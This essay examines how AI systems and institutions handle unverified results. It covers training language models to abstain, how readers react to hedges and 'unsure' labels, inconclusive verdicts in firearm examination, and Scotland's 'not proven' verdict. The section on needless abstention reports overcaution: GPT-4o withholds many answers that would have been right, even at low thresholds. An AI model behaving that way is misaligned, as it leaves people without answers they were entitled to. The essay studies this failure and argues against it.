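| Method | Average score | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | −0.141 | 79% | 43% |
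| Reinforcement learning, reward fixed at 75% | −0.027 | 46% | 31% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward follows the threshold | +0.009 | 28% | 22% |
| The model's own calibrated confidence | +0.024 | 20% | 23% |
| A second model that judges the answers | +0.042 | 31% | 14.5% |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | – |

All four kinds of reinforcement learning made the model much more careful than the prompt alone did, but they did not clearly differ from one another. The version whose reward followed the requested threshold scored higher than the fixed-reward version in two of three runs and lower in the third. Both responded weakly to the threshold. When it rose from 65% to 85%, coverage fell by 2.0 percentage points in the threshold-based version and by 2.2 in the fixed-reward version, although its reward had never depended on the threshold.

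Terven and colleagues point out one reason the threshold may be hard to learn. Under their scoring rule, a right answer earns exactly 1 point more than a wrong one, whatever the threshold. If all eight attempts give an answer, the threshold cancels out when their scores are compared, and the model learns nothing about it. The model can learn about the threshold only from groups of attempts that include both answers and abstentions.

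The second model's advantage in coverage came almost entirely from the stricter threshold. At the 65% threshold, the second model and the calibrated confidence each released about 40% of the answers. At 85%, the calibrated confidence released only two of 2,000 answers, while the second model released 21%, of which 11% were wrong. Training three copies of the second model took under two hours in total, compared with almost 24 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs.

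The automatic grading was too strict. In a review of 150 responses, 40 that the program had marked wrong were right. Correcting them barely changed the second model's lead on trivia questions. On the other dataset, NQ-Open, its score rose from −0.012 to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether answering was better than always abstaining.

An earlier experiment by the same group gives clearer support for penalising errors during training. They compared a penalty that depended on the threshold with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. The penalty raised the average score by 0.13 to 0.45 for all three models on both datasets. So training can make a model more cautious, even if it is hard to make that caution adjustable.

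### Small models and stated thresholds

Moon's study of open models found that a line naming "I abstain" mattered far more than the threshold. It also tested whether the models' decisions were consistent. A model that abstains on a question at a threshold of 50% should also abstain at 90%, but the models broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and one version broke it on 40%.

Abstention depended heavily on the wording. All but one of these prompts state a threshold of 75%:

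| Prompt | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Standard wording, with a request to be brief | 9% |
| Standard wording | 20% |
| Two paraphrases | 10% and 35% |
| The same rule expressed as point penalties | 24% |
| Permission to abstain, without a threshold | 55% |
| Standard wording, with "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, applied a threshold fairly well when Moon told them how likely an answer was to be right. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rate by only about 3 percentage points.

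Moon then trained OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its estimated chance of being right was above the threshold. Moon trained one version on thresholds of 50% and 90%, and another on 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

| Requested threshold | Coverage, two training thresholds | Coverage, four training thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 64% |
| 50% | 31% | 27% |
| 75% | 1% | 5% |

The first version answered fewer questions at a threshold of 30% than at 50%, when it should have answered more. The second version corrected this and did better than always abstaining at the new thresholds of 40% and 60%, but not at 75%. Small changes to the prompt could disrupt both versions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to a prompt with a threshold of 75% raised coverage to about 93%, so an operator who only wanted shorter replies would have removed nearly all abstention.

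Applying the threshold outside the model worked better. Moon again turned the model's judgements of its own answers into probabilities, then withheld answers whose probability fell below the threshold. For OLMo 3, this beat always abstaining at thresholds from 30% to 75%, but not at 90%. At 75%, the method gained nothing when the conversion was set using a hundred questions with known answers, but two hundred were enough.

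Despite these results, training may still work. The same training gave another model, Qwen2.5-7B, a positive score at a 75% threshold it had not been trained on, though this was a single run. Moon also cites Mohamadi and colleagues, who found that models each trained for a single penalty did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high. An archive that always needs the same threshold might therefore do better with a model trained only for that threshold.

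### Needless abstention

Withholding an answer that would have been right is also an error, and an evaluator can measure it by asking every question twice, once with the option to abstain and once without. The experiment on GPT-4o by Kumaran and colleagues did this:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has to answer | 63.7% | 36.3% | – |
| May abstain | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |

The option to abstain removed about 23 wrong answers per 100 questions, but it also removed about 34 right ones. It would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer loses more than about 1.5 times the points a right answer earns.

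GPT-4o also chose poorly which questions to skip. It was right on 69% of the questions it still answered. Assuming the option to abstain didn't change those answers, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it skipped. The prompt was partly responsible, since it said that some questions might have no correct option and that "It's better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a correct option.

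GPT-4o remained too cautious when the prompt stated a threshold. When its confidence was 80%, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of 46%. Moon notes that at a threshold of 10% it abstained on 47% of the questions, although even a random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right.

But losing a right answer is not always a bad decision. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 50%, the released version of OLMo 3 7B abstained on 483 of 500 questions. When it had to answer those 483, it got 32% right. If each answer had the same 32% chance of being right, abstaining on all of them would be correct, even though about 155 right answers would be lost. Abstaining on all of them is a mistake only if the model could have identified some answers that were more likely to be right. Moon's 12 models often could. At this threshold, the "I abstain" line let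 through only 7% of their answers, while applying the threshold outside the models released nearly half, and most of those were right.

AbstentionBench uses precision to detect needless abstention, because precision falls when a model abstains on answerable questions. Pan and colleagues report that Gemini 3 abstained perfectly on a set of controversial questions but had an accuracy of only 50%, which they attribute to "severe over-abstention". But its precision on that set was 100%, so it never abstained on a question it should have answered, and the low accuracy must come from wrong answers. There may have been very few of these, since the three commercial models had accuracies of exactly 50%, 75% and 100%, as they would if only four questions had reference answers.

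## How people and institutions treat an unverified result

A system that abstains gives up some answers that would have been right. In return, people have more reason to trust the answers it still gives, if it abstains on the right questions and readers understand what abstaining means. Experiments with readers, forensic examiners and juries suggest that getting people to understand an abstention is as hard as abstaining on the right questions.

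### What an answer is worth

Suppose an archive's system answers 100 questions about poetry prizes and gets 70 right. A reader who knows only this record should give each answer a 70% chance of being right. If the system instead abstains on 25 of the questions and gets 69 of the other 75 right, the reader should give each answer a 92% chance, even though the system has no more information about any poet than before.

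The answer "Berg won" shows that the system found evidence only if it would have abstained without any. If it would have named a winner anyway, a reader can't tell whether the answer is based on evidence.

Whether abstaining makes a system's other answers more trustworthy depends on which questions it skips. In the example, the 25 abstentions replaced 24 wrong answers and only one right one. If the system had picked 25 questions at random, it would have lost 17 or 18 right answers, and the rest would still be right only 70% of the time. A reader would then be wrong to trust those answers more because the system sometimes abstains.

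Current language models can't choose which answers to withhold nearly as well as the archive's system in the example. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews how well models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On realistic factual questions, a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one roughly 70% to 85% of the time. For the archive's system, that figure would be about 89% even if it could only sort its answers into "give" and "withhold". The paper also gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time and must discard over half of its valid answers to cut its error rate to 5%. Out of 100 questions, it would give fewer than 38 right answers and about two wrong ones, and would abstain on at least 60.

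The reader also needs to see the abstentions. Someone who asks one question and gets one answer can't tell whether the system ever abstains, so the archive has to publish its coverage and its selective risk (the error rate among the answers given). Claims the archive has not settled must also look different from those it has approved.

### When a missing label looks like approval

After the 2016 American election, Facebook began to mark some false news stories as "disputed". Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested how such labels affect how accurate people think unlabelled stories are. They showed 24 headlines, half of them false, to 5,271 Americans recruited online. For some participants, six of the twelve false headlines had the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Participants who saw no labels gave the false headlines an average accuracy rating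 of 0.220 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those who saw labels gave the labelled headlines an average of 0.187 and the unlabelled false headlines 0.229.

Those effects are tiny, perhaps because many people overlooked the label. In a second experiment, with 1,568 people who sometimes share political news, the researchers stamped "FALSE" in red across the pictures of three-quarters of the false headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true ones. The table shows how often people would consider sharing each kind of headline.

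| Headline | No labels | "FALSE" labels only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, labelled | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unlabelled | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, labelled | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unlabelled | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When only false headlines had labels, 38% of participants thought that fact-checkers had verified the unlabelled ones. With both labels in use, 16% did.

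It was reasonable for the first group to trust unlabelled headlines more. The researchers had told them that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, and that headlines found to be true would have no label. Of the 20 unlabelled headlines that each person saw, 16 were true, so an unlabelled headline had an 80% chance of being true, compared with 50% for headlines in general. Pennycook and colleagues make the same point with a Bayesian model, in which a missing warning always makes a headline somewhat more likely to be true. The harm comes from the four false unlabelled headlines, which also gained trust.

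On a real platform, the inference is much weaker. If half of all headlines are false and fact-checkers label one false headline in a hundred, an unlabelled headline has a 50.3% chance of being true, so readers should hardly react to a missing label. If they react as strongly as the participants did, the second experiment's figures imply that warnings would increase the overall sharing of false headlines when fewer than about a third of them are labelled. The first experiment's smaller effects imply a threshold nearer a fifth. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be weaker where people know that most headlines are unchecked.

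The "TRUE" labels solved this problem, but people were less willing to share unlabelled headlines, both true and false, than when no headline had a label. In the condition with "TRUE" labels, half of the unlabelled headlines were true, the same share as among all headlines, so the missing label was no evidence against them. None of the conditions labelled unchecked headlines as such, so the experiment can't show whether the word "unchecked" would have prevented this drop in sharing.

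If an archive marks only the prizes it has refuted, readers will probably assume that it has confirmed the others. It should also mark which prizes are verified and which are unverified.

### When "unsure" raises belief

An explicit statement of doubt can also have an unexpected effect. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, ran an experiment with 2,159 Americans and 40 real political headlines. They asked half of the participants whether they believed each headline and the other half whether they would share it. Some people saw only the headlines, while others also saw what ChatGPT, running the model GPT-3.5, had replied when asked whether each headline was likely to be true. Its verdicts were:

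| | "True" | "Unsure" | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT's replies did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. The gap between the shares of true and false headlines they believed shrank by 4.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled false dropped by about 13 points. Belief in the two false headlines that it had labeled uncertain rose by 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 16, and willingness to share them rose by about 10.

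Of the 15 headlines ChatGPT was unsure about, 13 were true, so someone who had seen the table would be right to believe a headline more after an "unsure" verdict. Participants might have noticed this pattern, since ChatGPT called most false headlines false. But then their belief in the 13 true headlines should also have risen, and DeVerna and colleagues report no significant rise. Another possible cause is that ChatGPT's unsure replies often began with "It is possible that", which a reader could easily take as mild support.

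The result also comes from an unplanned analysis of only two headlines, either of which may have been unusual. DeVerna and colleagues note that it contradicts earlier research in which people took an uncertain fact-check as a sign that the claim was false. It is therefore safer to conclude that readers don't reliably treat "unsure" as neutral than that an "unsure" verdict generally makes them more likely to believe a claim.

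ChatGPT's uncertainty about the true headlines may have come from their dates more than their content. They were more recent than the false ones, so they were less likely to be in its training data. If ChatGPT had given this reason, readers would have known that it lacked information a web search might find.

Fact-checks written by people worked much better, increasing the gap in belief between true and false headlines by 18 points. This doesn't show that readers trust people more than machines, because the human fact-checks gave a correct and definite verdict on all 40 headlines, whereas ChatGPT did so on 21. The researchers also collected the human fact-check group's responses about a year after the others.

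### How readers respond to hedges

A system may give an answer and express doubt about it, instead of abstaining. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
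| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The published figures are all multiples of 4%, which is consistent with 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. But the drop at "I'm not sure" is far too large to be chance, and a dozen similar phrases scored between 0% and 8%. Most readers, then, treat "I'm not sure, maybe it's Berg" as an abstention. That suits an obituary writer, who should not print the name anyway. But a researcher who only wants to know which poet's papers to open first loses a useful guess, and would do better with "about 60% likely".

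People can make better decisions when an AI system expresses doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

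The hedges also have to match the model's confidence in its answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared three language models' confidence in their answers with the confidence people had in those answers after reading an explanation. People's confidence was generally further from the models' real accuracy than the models' confidence was, and it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed for all three models when the researchers selected explanations according to the model's confidence. They applied this selection to responses they had already collected, so people might react differently if every explanation they saw followed the rule.

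### Inconclusive verdicts on firearms

Forensic examiners have used a third verdict for decades. A fired gun leaves marks on the cartridge case, the metal shell that held the powder and bullet. An examiner compares a cartridge case from a crime scene with those fired from a suspect's gun and reports an "identification" (the same gun), an "elimination" (a different gun) or "inconclusive".

Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons*, tested 218 examiners at the request of the American defence department. The study is often called the Ames study, after the laboratory that ran it. Each examiner received 15 sets, each with three cases from one gun and a fourth case to compare with them. In five sets the fourth case came from the same gun, and in ten it came from another gun of the same model. The results were:

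| Truth | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,075 | 11 | 4 |
| Different guns | 22 | 735 | 1,421 |

A false positive here is an identification when the guns were different, which could help convict an innocent person. Its rate depends on how one treats the 735 inconclusive verdicts.

| Treatment of inconclusive verdicts | Calculation | False-positive rate |
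|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 22 / 2,178 | 1.01% |
| Left out | 22 / 1,443 | 1.52% |
| Counted as errors | 757 / 2,178 | 34.8% |

Baldwin and colleagues published the lowest figure. They reasoned that an examiner who can't find enough detail to decide is right to say so. According to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022), studies of this kind almost always count inconclusive verdicts as correct. In 2016 a council of scientists that advised the American president told courts to expect an error rate of 1 in 66. Kaye reproduces the passage in *FA Error Rate and PCAST Report*. The rate matches the middle row, since 1,443 divided by 22 is about 66.

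In this study, an inconclusive verdict was strong evidence that the guns were different. Examiners gave one for 1% of the sets from the same gun and 34% of the sets from different guns, so the verdict was about 33 times as likely when the guns were different. A juror who had put the chance that the suspect's gun fired the case at 50% should have lowered it to about 3% after an inconclusive verdict from this study. But a juror who hears "inconclusive" will probably stay near 50%, and the defendant loses the benefit of that evidence.

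The figure would be less extreme in real investigations, because the guns in the study were new and left clear marks on almost every cartridge case. A damaged cartridge case from a crime scene may be inconclusive even if the suspect's gun fired it.

Much of the pattern came from the examiners' reporting habits. On the ten sets from different guns, 96 examiners never used "inconclusive" and 45 used it every time. Those 45 account for 450 of the 735 inconclusive verdicts. Some participants said they could not report an elimination when both cases came from the same model of gun and the same type of ammunition, so "inconclusive" was the only way they could report a pair that did not match.

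This is also why the 34.8% figure exaggerates the problem. Examiners who reported "identification" for matching pairs and "inconclusive" for the rest had separated the pairs correctly, even if "inconclusive" was an unhelpful word for the non-matching ones. Five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 actual false identifications.

### Is an inconclusive verdict ever an error?

Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, argue that an examiner who reports "inconclusive" has made a mistake if the marks are clear enough to decide. Reporting an identification when the marks are not clear enough is also a mistake, even if the guess happens to be right. When a study counts every inconclusive verdict as correct, examiners can lower their error rate by answering "inconclusive" on hard comparisons. In their *Commentary on* the article, Weller and Morris (2020)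 explain that one of the remedies Dror and Scurich propose is to have a panel of experts decide in advance which comparisons are inconclusive.

Biedermann and Kotsoglou opposed this in 2021, and Biedermann's 2026 commentary, *‘Inconclusives’: Divide and Conquer?*, restates the case. Either the same gun fired both cartridge cases or it did not, so a panel cannot discover a third possibility. An examiner who reports "inconclusive" has abstained, so there is no statement to compare with the truth. Somebody can call the abstention wrong only by deciding what the examiner ought to have reported, which is a value judgement.

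Biedermann is right that an inconclusive verdict is not a false statement, but people can still judge whether it was reasonable, just as they can judge a doctor's decision to send a patient home without a diagnosis. *Inconclusive Decisions and Error Rates in Forensic Science*, by Swofford, Lund and colleagues, distinguishes whether an examiner followed the method from how well the method tells matching pairs from non-matching ones. An inconclusive verdict can break the laboratory's rules without being false. Even when it follows them, it can show that the method seldom gives an answer.

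Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2020), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, compared several studies of firearm examiners. The rate of inconclusive verdicts differed starkly between regions with different customs for training and reporting. In some regions, as in the Ames study, it was notably higher when the items compared came from different guns than when they came from the same gun. The researchers proposed a common way to calculate error rates, but according to their research centre, CSAFE, they believe much work remains before anyone can state such a rate with confidence.

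A court doesn't need the researchers to agree on one rate if a study publishes all six counts, because a lawyer can use them to work out how often examiners identify the wrong gun, how often they fail to rule it out, and what an inconclusive verdict suggests. Biedermann also supports a proposal by Luby and Kadane to look at how inconclusive verdicts are distributed across examiners and pairs. A pair is probably hard if most examiners abstain on it, but if one examiner abstains on nearly every pair, the cause is more likely to be the examiner or the laboratory's rules.

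Biedermann would prefer to drop the three verdicts altogether and have examiners report how strongly the marks favour one explanation over the other. The examiners' professional association, AFTE, already goes some way towards this by dividing "inconclusive" into three kinds:

- the marks agree to some extent, but not enough for an identification;
- the marks are too few or too poor to show agreement or disagreement;
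- the marks disagree to some extent, but not enough for an elimination.

A court that is told which kind of inconclusive result an examiner reached knows which way the evidence leans. But some participants in the Ames study worked for agencies that did not let them make the distinction, so courts don't get this information from them.

### Scotland's "not proven" verdict

For about three centuries, Scottish juries could choose between "guilty", "not guilty" and "not proven". The last two were both acquittals with the same legal effect. But Boing Boing's *Scotland abolished its 300-year-old 'not proven' verdict* quotes a popular definition of "not proven", "not guilty, but don't do it again", and many people took the verdict to mean that the jury suspected the accused but lacked the evidence to convict.

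A third verdict also changes how people interpret the other two. Once "not proven" exists, people begin to hear "not guilty" as a finding of innocence and "not proven" as an accusation, although neither verdict has that meaning in law. Similarly, in the headlines experiment, labeling some stories "FALSE" changed how people saw the others.

The "not proven" verdict may also have affected how many people juries convicted. A 2019 study for the Scottish Government by Ormston, Chalmers and colleagues used 64 mock juries with 969 jurors in total. Individual jurors were less likely to favour a guilty verdict when "not proven" was available, and they had inconsistent ideas of what it meant. Some jurors who would otherwise have voted to convict apparently used it as a compromise, so it did more than divide the acquittals into two groups. Whether that was a fault depends on whether those jurors should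 have convicted, which a mock trial can't show.

The Scottish Parliament's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* (2025), passed on 17 September 2025, abolished the not proven verdict from 1 January 2026. The change does not apply to trials already under way on that date. The Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) explains that it covers jury trials in which the court had not yet read the indictment to the jury, and trials without a jury in which the first witness had not yet taken the oath. The Law Society still had significant concerns about the reform a few days before it began.

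On the same day, the votes needed for a conviction rose from eight of the 15 jurors (a simple majority) to ten (two-thirds). If the mock juries are a good guide, removing "not proven" will produce more convictions, while the higher majority should produce fewer. Comparing conviction rates before and after 2026 therefore can't show the effect of either change alone. According to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* (2025), the reforms also allow more detailed research into how real juries deliberate, which may help separate the two effects.

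Scottish juries didn't give reasons for their verdicts. A "not proven" verdict could mean that a witness had seemed unreliable, that evidence was missing, or that the jurors had compromised. The accused and the public could only guess which, and nobody could tell what further evidence would have changed the result. An archive or a fact-checker can explain why it left a claim unverified.

### What a useful unverified report contains

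An archive that can't determine whether Berg won should tell the reader what it searched, why the check failed and what would settle the claim. If the evidence favors one answer, the archive should say that too.

| Part of the report | Example for Berg | What a reader may assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| What the archive searched, and when | "We searched the local newspaper for 1987 in May 2026. The same search finds nine in ten known winners." | Nobody looked, or somebody looked everywhere |
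| Why the check failed | "The jury's minutes for 1987 are missing." | There is something doubtful about Berg |
| Which way the evidence leans | "We found no report that she won, which makes a win less likely." | The chances are even |
| What would settle the claim | "The sponsor's accounts would show who received the money." | Nobody will ever know |

A report of an unverified result should say near the top why verification failed. Readers who learn that the minutes are missing have no reason to suspect Berg of inventing her prize, whereas "we could not confirm this prize" can easily read as a polite accusation. The reason also has to be specific, because a missing box and a crashed program call for different responses.

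Reports lack the last row more often than any other, although it may be the most useful to a researcher. It gives somebody a specific task, finding the sponsor's accounts, and the archive can use it to decide when to reopen the case. If nothing could settle the claim because every relevant record burned, the report should include that too, so that nobody spends another week looking.

The report's writer should choose wording with the experiments in mind. "It is possible that Berg won" is true, but a reader may take it as support for the claim, as perhaps happened with ChatGPT's replies. "We do not know whether Berg won" doesn't suggest support. The writer should also state the claim's status separately from any estimate of its probability, so that a reader who sees "less likely" doesn't record the claim about the prize as refuted.

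In one version of DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, participants had to click a button to see each fact-check. About half opened nearly all 40, and the other half opened seven or eight on average. If an archive shows only the word "unverified" and puts its reasons behind a link, many readers will probably see only the word. A short sentence beside the label, such as "the minutes for 1987 are missing", would reach more of them than a full account on another page.
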